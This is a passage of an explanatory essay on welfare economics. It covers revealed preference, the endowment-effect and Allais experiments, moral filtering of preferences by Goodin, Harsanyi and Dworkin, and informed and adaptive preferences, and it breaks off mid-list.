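# Laundered and purified preferences in welfare economics and public policy

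## How economists read welfare from choices, and where the reading fails

Welfare economics studies whether a policy, a tax or a market leaves people better or worse off. It usually measures this by preference satisfaction, so a change makes someone better off if they prefer the result to what they would otherwise have had. But some preferences seem to be a poor guide to anybody's good because they are cruel, rest on a factual mistake, or flip when the same choice is worded differently. Economists and philosophers have therefore proposed ways of correcting preferences before counting them. Preference laundering excludes or discounts some preferences, usually on moral or political grounds. Preference purification reconstructs what a person would have chosen without mistakes and uses that to measure their welfare.

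Governments routinely use this kind of economics. British departments must follow the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant public spending. Its concept of social value comes from welfare economics, and it requires analysts to express costs and benefits in pounds wherever they can. Analysts usually have to value things that nobody sells, such as clean air or a quiet street, using what people choose or what they say they would pay, so unreliable choices make the valuations unreliable.

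### Preferences, choices and welfare

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. A choice is the act of taking one of the options on offer. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. People have preferences about many things they never get to choose between, such as which lottery prize they win, and they can choose things that do them no good. So an economist who reads welfare from choices makes two inferences, one from choice to preference and another from preference to welfare.

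Until the early twentieth century, most economists thought that people decide by seeking pleasure, and they derived preference from that. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should use rankings instead. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices alone, with no reference to mental states. Few economists followed him all the way, according to *Preferences* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but economists still infer a person's ranking of options from what the person chooses. Such a ranking is called a revealed preference. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008), by the economist Douglas Bernheim, gives the simplest form: when choices are consistent, "x is strictly revealed preferred to y" just means that the person chooses x, and not y, from the set {x, y}.

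Consistency here comes down to a few conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them equal.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z.
- **Independence of context.** The ranking of x and y does not depend on what else is on the menu or on how someone presents the choice.

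The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each preferred swap, can keep trading round the circle, ending each round with the original stamp and thirty cents less. Economists use the weak axiom of revealed preference, which concerns C(M), the options a person is willing to pick from a menu M. If x is in C(M) and y is also on M, then on any other menu N that offers both, y can be in C(N) only if x is too. If people pick exactly one option from each menu, someone who takes x while y is available never takes y while x is available.

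Choices can violate the axiom and still make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness but takes an apple when there is also an orange. Her choices are reasonable because leaving the host with an empty bowl is a different act from taking one of two pieces of fruit.

The harder cases involve frames. A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented, such as the order of dishes on a cafeteria counter. It can change what people choose, but the analyst assumes that the feature itself doesn't matter to their welfare. Bernheim and his co-author Antonio Rangel call it an ancillary condition. Calling something a frame already involves a judgment about what matters, and Erna's empty bowl shows how that judgment could go wrong.

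### Three premises

In 2016, Bernheim set out three premises that standard welfare economics uses to infer welfare from choices: each person is the best judge of his or her own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern those judgments, and preferences guide choices because people try to benefit themselves when they choose.

Together, the three premises let economists answer a question that looks like a matter of opinion, whether someone is better off, by answering a factual one, what that person would choose. Suppose a policy will lead Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Under the premises, economists can determine whether she is better off by finding out whether she would choose the salad over the sandwich.

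Bernheim gives two reasons to defer to Norma. It is her life, so her view of it has a special claim, and her experience is private, so other people can only guess at how she feels. In the 2008 paper he also notes that one might respect choices whether or not she is a good judge, because a general policy of doing so makes for better government or because choice has moral weight of its own.

Philosophers have long attacked these premises, and some of their objections apply even to people whose choices are perfectly consistent. Bernheim describes a decision maker who can split a sum of money evenly with a partner or keep it all, and who always splits it to avoid feeling guilty. That person might be happier still if somebody else imposed the selfish division, since they would get all the money without the guilt. No choice will reveal this, because anyone who accepts an offer to have the division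 imposed is still responsible for accepting it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson responded to such worries with the weaker claim that preferences are good but fallible evidence of welfare, not what welfare consists of. Sarch (2015) replies in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that this does not yet fully solve the problem. At the least, someone who treats preferences as evidence has to show when that evidence is reliable.

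Behavioral economics, which uses psychology to study how people decide, raises a different problem. Its findings bear on whether people have a single stable ranking for their choices to reveal. Bernheim, who states the second premise, rejects it as untenable.

### Mugs, snacks and gambles

In *Experimental tests*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) report an experiment with 77 students at Simon Fraser University. They gave each student in one random group a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it at each of a list of prices from $0 to $9.25. A second group, the choosers, had no mug and said at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the cash. Both groups faced materially the same decision, to leave with a mug or with money. Yet the median valuation was $7.12 among sellers and $3.12 among choosers. A third group, buyers who would have to spend their own money, valued the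 mug at $2.87. Since this was close to the choosers' figure, the gap came mostly from sellers' reluctance to give up the mug. Differences in wealth cannot explain the gap, because sellers and choosers were equally well off. A repeat with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, with price tags left on the mugs, produced medians of $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

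To remove any incentive to bargain, Kahneman and colleagues told students in a related experiment that a random draw would fix the price, so nobody could gain by overstating a value. The median selling price was still more than twice the median buying price. They also describe an earlier study by Knetsch that involved no money. Among students who began with a mug and could swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate, 89 percent ended up with the mug, compared with 10 percent of those who began with the chocolate and 56 percent of those who simply chose between the two. Each group contained different students, so the conflict is between groups rather than within individuals, but it is unusually stark at the population level.

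The gap between choosers' and sellers' valuations also affects cost-benefit analysis. If a university could give every student a mug at a cost of $5 apiece, the mugs would be worth less than they cost at the choosers' median valuation, but more than they cost at the sellers' median.

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack to arrive one week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. The options were fruit on one side and chocolate bars, crisps or nuts on the other. The employees also made their choice at one of those two times of day, which gave four groups of 50.

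| Snack to arrive | Chose unhealthy, deciding after lunch | Chose unhealthy, deciding late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| After lunch | 13 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Late afternoon | 27 of 50 | 39 of 50 |

A hungry person may reasonably want something more filling, so the difference between the rows is easy to defend. The difference between the columns is harder to defend, because how hungry someone is on a Tuesday afternoon has no obvious bearing on what they should eat the following Tuesday.

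A week later, Read and van Leeuwen came back and let everyone choose again. Of those who had ordered fruit, between 62 and 82 percent, depending on the group, now took the unhealthy snack. Hardly anyone switched the other way. Nothing in the data shows that the choice people made in advance was wiser than the one they made when they were about to eat.

The last case is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised to test expected utility theory. Under that theory, a rational person gives each outcome a number, its utility U, and prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, sets out two situations with two gambles in each.

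| Situation | Gamble | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| 1 | Gamble 2 | $2,500,000 with probability 0.10; $500,000 with probability 0.89; nothing with probability 0.01 |
| 2 | Gamble 3 | $500,000 with probability 0.11; nothing with probability 0.89 |
| 2 | Gamble 4 | $2,500,000 with probability 0.10; nothing with probability 0.90 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because a small risk of ending up with nothing seems too high a price for a chance at the larger fortune. Many of the same people prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because the odds are nearly equal and the prize is five times as large. No assignment of utilities allows both. Preferring Gamble 1 requires

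U($500,000) > 0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.89 U($500,000) + 0.01 U($0).

Subtracting 0.89 U($500,000) from each side leaves

0.11 U($500,000) > 0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.01 U($0).

Preferring Gamble 4 requires

0.10 U($2,500,000) + 0.90 U($0) > 0.11 U($500,000) + 0.89 U($0),

and subtracting 0.89 U($0) from each side gives the previous inequality with its sign reversed.

At a symposium in Paris in May 1952, Allais put the two situations over lunch to Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave expected utility theory its classic axioms. Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

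### Which choice is the mistake?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use these three cases to argue that an inconsistency between choices does not show which choice to correct. Much of the later dispute depends on this point. Being told that one already owns a mug is hardly a good reason to double its value, and in that sense the pattern is irrational. But this leaves open whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. The same is true of the choice between the apple and the Mars bar.

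Dietrich and colleagues give a minimal example in which someone picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. If a transitive ranking lies behind these picks, at least one of them conflicts with it. Reversing any one of the three would make the choices consistent, but each reversal yields a different ranking. To decide which pick to reverse, an economist needs evidence that something went wrong in how the person formed one particular preference.

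Savage's own recovery illustrates this. Savage imagined the four gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one picks within a situation, so only tickets 1 to 11 matter, and for those tickets the two situations are identical. Both choices depend on whether one would give up a sure $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. Savage would not, and so kept Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote of having corrected an error. But by Savage's own account, refusing that trade was purely a matter of personal taste. A bolder person could follow the same argument, keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Savage also allowed that anyone who still holds the conflicting pair after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle, in which case the error lies in the theory.

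Sometimes the mistake is easy to find. In some retail energy markets, rival suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to pay more. Wilson and Waddams Price, in *Do consumers switch to the best supplier?* (2010), examined two sets of data on British electricity customers who had changed supplier purely to save money. In aggregate, these customers captured less than half of the available savings, and at least 17 percent of them ended up worse off. The effort of searching could explain why customers missed savings, but not why some switched to a worse deal.

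As Infante and colleagues observe, this case is tractable because price ranks the options independently of the customer's state of mind. Mugs and Mars bars have no such ranking. Even with energy, it helps that these customers had a single stated aim. *Switching Energy Suppliers*, a study of a collective switching scheme in Britain, records households that could have cut their bills with little further effort but did not take up the offer. Inertia may explain this, or the households may have cared about something besides the bill.

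### Three grounds for setting a preference aside

Conflict between choices is only one reason to doubt a preference, and critics of preference satisfaction often run several together. A preference may be objectionable. A man who wants families of another religion kept out of the street may know all the relevant facts and reason without a slip. To leave that wish out of a social decision is to launder preferences, and the case for doing so is moral or political; nobody need pretend that it serves the man's own interests. (Some writers use the word more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to any filtering of preferences before they count towards a person's welfare.)

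A preference may be uninformed. A diner with a nut allergy who orders a dish without knowing that it contains nuts does not want what is about to arrive. The remedy is to look for the person's informed preference, meaning what they would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned soundly. This raises a practical difficulty as much as a philosophical one, because informed preferences are hypothetical and economists have no easy way to work them out from a person's actual preferences and circumstances.

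A preference may also come from faulty reasoning, as when an electricity customer can see both tariffs but picks the more expensive one by mistake. Purification tries to correct such errors. It overlaps with informed preference because both require sound reasoning, but purification usually starts from conflicting choices and works back to a consistent "true" or latent preference that supposedly underlies them. This is difficult with the mug sellers, who could see the mug and the price list, and whose wish for $7.12 was not immoral. To discount their answer, an economist has to find a fault in how they reached it, and then explain why the choosers' $3.12 is free of one.

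## Laundering: excluding preferences on moral and political grounds

Suppose a sadist enjoys watching someone suffer as much as a hungry person enjoys a meal. A society that only adds up satisfied preferences would count the two pleasures equally. In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter first published in 1986, Goodin (1995) writes that such cases are a recurring problem for utilitarianism and other theories that rank policies by how far they give people what they want. Correcting people's mistakes doesn't solve the problem when the sadist's preference doesn't rest on one.

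Some utilitarians reply that the problem never arises in practice. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews so intensely that satisfying the wish would outweigh the suffering it caused. The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that numbers can do the work of intensity. If each of m victims loses s units of utility and each of n persecutors gains g, persecution raises the total whenever

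n × g > m × s, or n > ms/g.

However small g is, a large enough majority will pass that threshold. If officials count only a fraction d of the persecutors' pleasure, the threshold rises to ms/(dg), which is still a finite number of people unless d = 0. The objection also applies to cases less extreme than genocide. Chang thinks it quite realistic that racist or xenophobic preferences could tip a close decision about segregation or immigration.

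### Filtering inputs and filtering outputs

The familiar remedy is to give people rights, which forbid certain decisions however many people want them. Goodin calls this an output filter because it removes options from the social decision. With an input filter, officials instead leave out certain preferences when they add up what people want.

Excluding preferences (an input filter) and ruling out options (an output filter) can lead to different results. A constitution may forbid a town to expel a minority, but its officials can still count the majority's dislike when they decide where to put the minority's school. Ruling out an option also overrides anyone who wanted it for a decent reason. Goodin's main argument for input filters, though, is that respect requires them, because a government insults a citizen by weighing the pleasure others would take in humiliating that citizen, even if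 it then decides against them.

American law has something close to an input filter. In *Palmore v. Sidoti*, a 1984 case that Chang cites, the Supreme Court held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child on the ground that she had married a man of another race. The justices wrote that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect."

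### Reasons people already have

Goodin hopes to justify most laundering by appealing to people's own preferences, so that preference satisfaction remains the foundation. The simplest case is someone who dislikes his neighbours because of their race and wishes he didn't. Officials who ignore the dislike are respecting a preference he has about his own preferences.

Another ground for excluding preferences is reciprocal forbearance. Most people have some wish to meddle in how others live, and most would give it up if everybody else did the same. Goodin thinks that even a hypothetical agreement to do so justifies excluding these wishes.

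He also adapts Hegel's paradox of the master and the slave to the case of the sadist. Humiliating a man is more satisfying than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's dignity. So the sadist's pleasure implies that he prefers public policy to uphold the dignity he attacks, whatever he says he wants.

This last argument is ingenious but weak. At most, the sadist needs his victims to have standing in other people's eyes, and he can want that while wanting an exception for himself. A sadist who simply likes to cause pain doesn't need even that. The argument from forbearance is better, but it applies only among people who can imagine needing forbearance in return. Goodin concedes that some minorities are so permanent that the majority will never need their forbearance, and in those cases he relies on moral principles that the majority has absorbed. The appeal to second-order preferences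 is the most convincing of the three, but it applies only to bigots who wish they weren't bigoted.

### Harsanyi's filter and Dworkin's

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, starts from a utilitarian formula. Social utility is the average of everyone's individual utility:

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n.

Harsanyi, an economist, derives this by asking which society a rational person would choose if they had an equal chance of occupying each position in it. He then excludes from each person's utility function, U, any preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they are among the person's "true" preferences, those that would survive full information and careful reasoning. In his view, all moral obligations to other people rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt another out of malice. People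 who harbour ill will remain members of the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality is excluded from it.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, for how goods and opportunities go to others. His example is a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he holds black people in contempt, an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences, so he would exclude benevolent preferences about others as well as malicious ones.

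A simple model divides each person's utility into a personal part p, a sympathetic part a and a hostile part h. Unfiltered utilitarianism adds up p + a + h. Harsanyi's filter leaves p + a, and Dworkin's leaves p.

Consider a town council that is deciding whether to house ten refugees in an empty building. This example assumes that everybody's satisfactions can be measured on a common scale, which Harsanyi thinks possible and many economists doubt.

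| Group | Reason | All preferences | Harsanyi | Dworkin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 refugees | Want a home (+5 each) | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| 30 neighbours | Would lose their parking (−2 each) | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| 20 residents | Dislike foreigners (−2 each) | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 residents | Feel for the refugees (+1 each) | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **−20** | **+20** | **−10** |

If every preference counts, the council refuses because of the hostility. Without it, the total would be +20. Harsanyi's filter removes the hostility, so the council approves. Dworkin's filter removes the sympathy as well, so the parking outweighs the homes and the council refuses again. A show of hands would give the same decisions: 50 to 40 against with every vote counted, 40 to 30 in favour under Harsanyi's filter and 30 to 10 against under Dworkin's. On Goodin's second-order ground, if 15 of the 20 hostile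 residents wish they could get rid of the feeling, the council can ignore their hostility and the total is +10.

### Why exclude kindness?

Dworkin's reason is that a person's claims should not depend on how popular that person is. In the example, each refugee's own interest in a home is worth 5 units. If officials also count the sympathisers' preferences and nobody is hostile, each home is worth 8, but if they count the hostile residents' preferences and nobody is sympathetic, it is worth 1. Dworkin's filter is the only one under which each home is worth 5 in both cases.

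Many people will still object to this. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, a lawyer named Winger argued that the case for welfare programmes, or for any charity, must depend on external preferences. This overstates the difficulty, because the recipients' own need for food or shelter is a personal preference, and it often outweighs what the taxpayers lose. But Dworkin's filter does make it harder to justify helping people when, as in the table, their own interests fall just short.

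Partial affection is a better argument for Dworkin's position. Chang describes a white man who bears black people no ill will, and even enjoys their success, but enjoys the success of other whites more. His preference involves no sadism, envy, resentment or malice, so Harsanyi's filter does not exclude it. If enough people share it, public spending will favour whites. Harsanyi later moved towards Dworkin's position and, as Chang notes, in 1988 endorsed excluding all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

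The wider filter can exclude too much, however. Dworkin would also discard some preferences about a person's own life if they depend on moral views about others, such as an ascetic's preference to consume little so that others can have more. Chang gives the example of people who recycle out of conviction. If their satisfaction doesn't count, a planner sees only wasted time and has a reason to discourage them. Chang proposes counting moral convictions when they shape what people want for their own lives, and excluding them only when they concern how others should live. The preferences of both the ascetic and the recyclers would then count.

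### Does exclusion treat people equally?

Dworkin originally objected that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. The refugees' opponents have their own interests counted and then also influence how much the refugees' interests count. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that excluding external preferences looks more like undercounting, because someone who cares deeply about how others live has that concern ignored.

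Chang agrees with Hart that counting a preference looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided, on other grounds, that it shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it.

Dworkin's fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jewish. Utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight. The Nazi's preference is itself a political theory that contradicts this principle, and Dworkin thinks a utilitarian cannot consistently treat the theory as false and also work to satisfy the preference.

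Chang doubts that this is a contradiction, since one can think a view false and still give its holders what they want. But utilitarians who did so would be in the odd position of sacrificing some people's personal interests to a doctrine they themselves reject, merely because it is popular. The argument also excludes the wrong preferences. It rules out those based on any rival political theory, including egalitarian ones such as John Rawls's, but not those based on tribal favouritism, which need not involve any theory. Chang instead argues that utilitarianism appeals to people because it is impartial, and that an impartial observer has no reason to count preferences based on unequal concern for others.

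Hart's objection is much weaker here. The 20 hostile residents' preferences about housing, safety and parking still count in full, and the same rule excludes the refugees' own hostile preferences, so nobody's preferences are ignored entirely. Whether this is equal treatment depends on whether one thinks people have an equal claim to a say over their neighbours' lives, and adding up utilities cannot settle that question.

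### The moral theory behind the filter

Preference satisfaction appealed to economists partly because it seemed to spare them from judging what people ought to want. It loses this appeal when considered preferences are filtered out against their holders' wishes. Chang concedes that a theory that evaluates satisfactions by their source as well as their size is no longer utilitarian in the usual sense.

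Harsanyi's exclusion is more awkward because it does not follow from his own derivation. Someone with an equal chance of being anybody in a society has some chance of being the sadist, and so would include the sadist's pleasure in the average. To remove it, Harsanyi has to appeal to human sympathy as an additional principle, which may be a good one.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell would rather count everything. They argue that any rule which gives weight to something besides individuals' overall utility will sometimes make every single person worse off. An example by Amartya Sen shows how this can happen. A prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. The prude would dislike reading it, but would dislike even more the thought of the other man enjoying it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would like even more the thought of the prude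 squirming through it. With illustrative numbers:

| Who reads it | Prude's utility | Lewd man's utility | Sum of personal preferences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lewd man | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| The prude | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Dworkin's filter, the lewd man gets the book, but both men would prefer the prude to read it. This violates the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank the first higher.

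Chang, building on work by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, replies that the two men should be allowed to trade. Each has a right to decide what he reads and may give it up. An external preference then overrides a personal one only when the same person holds both and chooses between them. More generally, a theory of fairness can put unanimity first and filter preferences only where people's preferences conflict. This answers the charge that a filter must sometimes leave everyone worse off. It does not resolve the refugee case, where somebody loses whatever the council does, and the filter needs a separate moral defence there.

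### Who draws up the list?

Harsanyi gives four examples of antisocial preferences but no test for identifying others. He admits in a note that utilitarian philosophy still lacks a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. Even the four are not always easy to identify. A tenant who resents his landlord's inherited fortune may be envious, or he may have a view about justice, and a hostile official could easily classify that view as envy. Dworkin's apparently clearer distinction between personal and external preferences depends on what counts as a "good". If the pleasure of living in an all-white town is a good that its residents enjoy, their preference for such a town counts as personal.

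Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, observe that nobody had proposed a systematic procedure for laundering, and suggest testing people's tastes against their own values. Their example is a member of parliament who campaigns against illegal immigration while employing an illegal immigrant as a babysitter. If everyone had his tastes, and a rule he accepts turned those tastes into policy, the result would be the open border he opposes. The test reveals the inconsistency but does not settle whether he should dismiss the babysitter or change his politics. A politician who disliked foreigners in private as much as in public would presumably pass the test.

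If people screen their own preferences when they have to decide something together, perhaps nobody needs to list which preferences to exclude. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because they gave more weight to the community's interests as the meetings went on. He also cites evidence that American voters respond more to the state of the national economy than to their own finances. His explanation is that a single vote almost never decides an election, so self-interest gives people little reason to vote, and those who do vote are mostly taking a moral stand. But hatred can be a moral stand too, and a voter who expresses it risks just as little. Goodin acknowledges in a note that people may behave more fanatically in politics than in private.

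In *The Market and the Forum*, the political theorist Elster argues that it makes sense to take consumers' preferences as given because their choices mainly affect themselves, but that citizens choose between outcomes that affect other people, who may legitimately object to being governed by spite. He discusses the view, which he associates with Jürgen Habermas, that politics should change such preferences through debate instead of adding them up or filtering them. This view assumes that everyone in a public debate has to appeal to the common good, because nobody can defend a policy just by saying "it is good for me". It also assumes that people who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it.

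Elster is sympathetic, but he doubts that debate can achieve all this. Time runs out before everyone agrees, so people will still have to vote. Those with time to take part are disproportionately privileged. Groups can reinforce their members' prejudices as well as correct them, and agreement may reflect conformity more than reason. People are also good at finding theories of the common good that favour themselves. In the refugee example, the 20 hostile residents would soon learn to talk about parking instead, and some would sincerely come to believe that parking was their concern.

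Goodin's practical proposal faces the same difficulty, and he accepts it. He would extend the rules of parliamentary debate, which already forbid members to insult one another, to forbid openly racist justifications for laws. Members could still vote as their constituents wished, and everyone might know their real reasons. Goodin calls the result a polite fiction, but thinks it worth having because public insults are themselves harmful.

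An election cannot separate the personal part of a vote from the external part, and voters often could not separate them either. Dworkin would therefore identify the kinds of decision that external preferences are especially likely to have produced, such as bans on unpopular speech or on other people's sexual relationships, and give individuals rights against them. These rights are output filters in Goodin's sense, although Dworkin's reason for having them is that the inputs are tainted. They are cruder than laundering, since they also block the occasional majority with innocent motives, but a court can enforce them without finding out each voter's motives.

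## Informed preferences: what a person would want with the facts and sound reasoning

Many bad preferences harm only the person who holds them, so the moral grounds for laundering don't apply. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and prefers drug B to drug A because he thinks B is the best treatment. In fact A is the best treatment and B would be quite ineffective, so a doctor who gave him B would hardly be serving his interests.

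In a 1977 paper, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences are those shown in behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, after reasoning with the greatest possible care, and in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted social utility to count true preferences, which he later renamed informed preferences.

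Harsanyi thinks that relying on informed preferences is consistent with a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that people's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for them. Peter, for example, could become either a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. A friend may reasonably tell him that he has misjudged his talents or his chances of finding a job, because those are mistakes by Peter's own standards. But if Peter doesn't care which subject is nobler, Harsanyi sees no rational argument that Peter should have chosen mathematics for its greater intrinsic worth.

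Nobody can observe an informed preference directly. Harsanyi suggests inferring it from the person's actual preferences plus the facts, as with Ron, or from what most knowledgeable people want. He admits in a note that analysts can only use the best information they have, so two analysts who disagree about the facts will attribute different informed preferences to the same patient. He also thinks that knowing better doesn't entitle anyone to use force, except to prevent intolerable damage to the person or serious damage to innocent bystanders. He would refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but would not physically stop him from drinking.

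### Three tests and a smoker

Ron's case is easy because he would change his mind as soon as he learned the facts. Harsanyi's harder case is Jack, a heavy smoker who decides after much thought that the pleasure isn't worth the long-run risk to his health, but keeps smoking. An economist who looked only at Jack's purchases would conclude that he prefers to smoke.

Harsanyi disagrees. Jack's desire to smoke may be stronger than his desire to quit, in that he feels it more intensely and acts on it. But if Jack could choose which desire to have satisfied, he would choose the desire to quit, and for Harsanyi that choice is his preference. Asking a doctor for help would show that he means it. Harsanyi also says that if drug addicts carefully weigh the facts and decide they are better off continuing, this is their informed preference.

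The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a different test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the consequences of satisfying a desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. The desire is rational only if it survives this process. If Jack's craving survives, it counts as rational even though he wishes it gone. Harsanyi finds this unacceptable and asks why an addict should let a psychological procedure outside his rational control decide the matter when he could try medication or hypnosis instead.

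Harsanyi is right about established smokers, since a craving that persists however many pictures of diseased lungs they see may show only how addictive nicotine is. Brandt's test works better for people who haven't started smoking. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. If facts and logic can extinguish his desire to start, he will refrain, and he will benefit at 60 even though at 20 he never cared much about his older self.

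In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination and flawless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. He calls the improved person A+. A's good is what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were in A's actual condition. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids.

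A fully informed Jack would know how hard withdrawal would be, how likely a relapse was, and what another twenty years of smoking would do to him. He would probably want the actual Jack to quit, though he might well let a Jack of 85 enjoy his cigarettes. He might also want the actual Jack to do things that he would have no reason to do himself. Railton notes that A+, the fully informed version of a person A, needs no more information but could still want A to get some.

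Harsanyi's condition about the state of mind can exclude a preference even when its holder knows the facts. He describes neurotics who wash their hands astonishingly often for no obvious reason. Such a person may know everything about germs, so facts alone won't correct the preference. Harsanyi sets it aside as spurious because it comes from an inner compulsion. That seems sensible for hand-washing, but it means that an analyst must sometimes judge where a preference came from as well as what its holder knows.

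### When there was little to want

The same question about origins arises for people who are neither ill nor misinformed. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter in Sen and Williams's volume, Elster starts from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If only preferences count, the fox loses nothing by going without. Yet he rejects the grapes only because he can't have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. In the French version, the fox thinks the grapes are too green, a false belief that information could correct. Elster is more interested in a fox who judges the grapes correctly but has stopped wanting them.

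Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If he still prefers it after moving back, he has probably learned something, and his new preference deserves more weight than the old one. If he goes back to preferring the country, he may just get used to wherever he is. Elster also distinguishes adaptation, which happens without a person's awareness, from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

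To detect it, Elster tentatively proposes a condition. Let P₁ be a person's strict preferences when one set of options is available, and P₂ the preferences when another set is. For the preferences to be autonomous, there should be no x and y such that

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Losing options may leave someone indifferent between things they used to rank, but it should not reverse the ranking. Elster imagines a free civilian who prefers being free to being a prisoner in a concentration camp, and being a prisoner to being a guard. Once inside, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free. We can tell that his new preferences violate the condition because we can compare them with his earlier ones. The condition would be much harder to apply to someone who grew up with few options and has no earlier ranking.

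Elster thinks that adaptive preferences can defeat a utilitarian calculation altogether. Suppose that the Industrial Revolution made people richer but raised their wants even faster. With made-up totals for everyone's satisfaction:

| Society | Total satisfaction with pre-industrial wants | Total satisfaction with industrial wants |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 10 | 5 |
| Industrial | 7 | 8 |
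| Industrial, with the gains more widely shared | 6 | 9 |

People's satisfaction falls from 10 to 8, so a utilitarian who can add up satisfactions should regret the change. But nobody who has acquired the new wants would go back, since their satisfaction would then fall from 8 to 5. If satisfactions can only be ranked, not added, each society ranks higher by the wants people have in it, so there is no verdict. Elster finds it unacceptable to recommend the earlier, more contented society, because he thinks freeing people from adaptive preferences can be worth some frustration. He admits a gap in this argument, since some of the frustration might have come from unrealistic hopes, which a utilitarian could dismiss as a mistake.

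The political worry is that contentment of this kind can make deprivation look acceptable. Sen and Williams point out that someone under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom, even though it may be valuable to them. Elsewhere Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, just after the Bengal famine, in which about half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. The survey concerns how people saw their health more than what they wanted, and a medical examination might have changed the widows' answers. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's case of Jayamma, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), is closer to Elster's fox. Jayamma carried bricks for decades at a kiln in Kerala, where women were never promoted to the better-paid work that the men did. She knew what the men earned and accepted the arrangement as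 the way things were.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader objects to treating people like Jayamma as if they could no longer judge their own lives. A woman who eats less than her husband and sons may be protecting her standing in a household she depends on. Calling her preference defective insults her and encourages officials to overrule her without asking what she was trying to achieve. Khader still wants development workers to question preferences that keep people from a basically decent life, but by deliberating with the people who hold them.

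This is a good reason not to infer that someone's mind is damaged because her situation is bad, but it doesn't justify taking her preference at face value. The woman prefers a small meal with her family's goodwill to a large meal without it. We can't infer from this how she would rank a large meal with their goodwill, because nobody has offered her that option.

### Could anyone know enough to judge?

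The more ambitious versions of the informed-preference view, such as Railton's, depend on three claims:

- Someone could fully appreciate every life open to a person and still be recognisably that person.
- This adviser would arrive at a single ranking of those lives.
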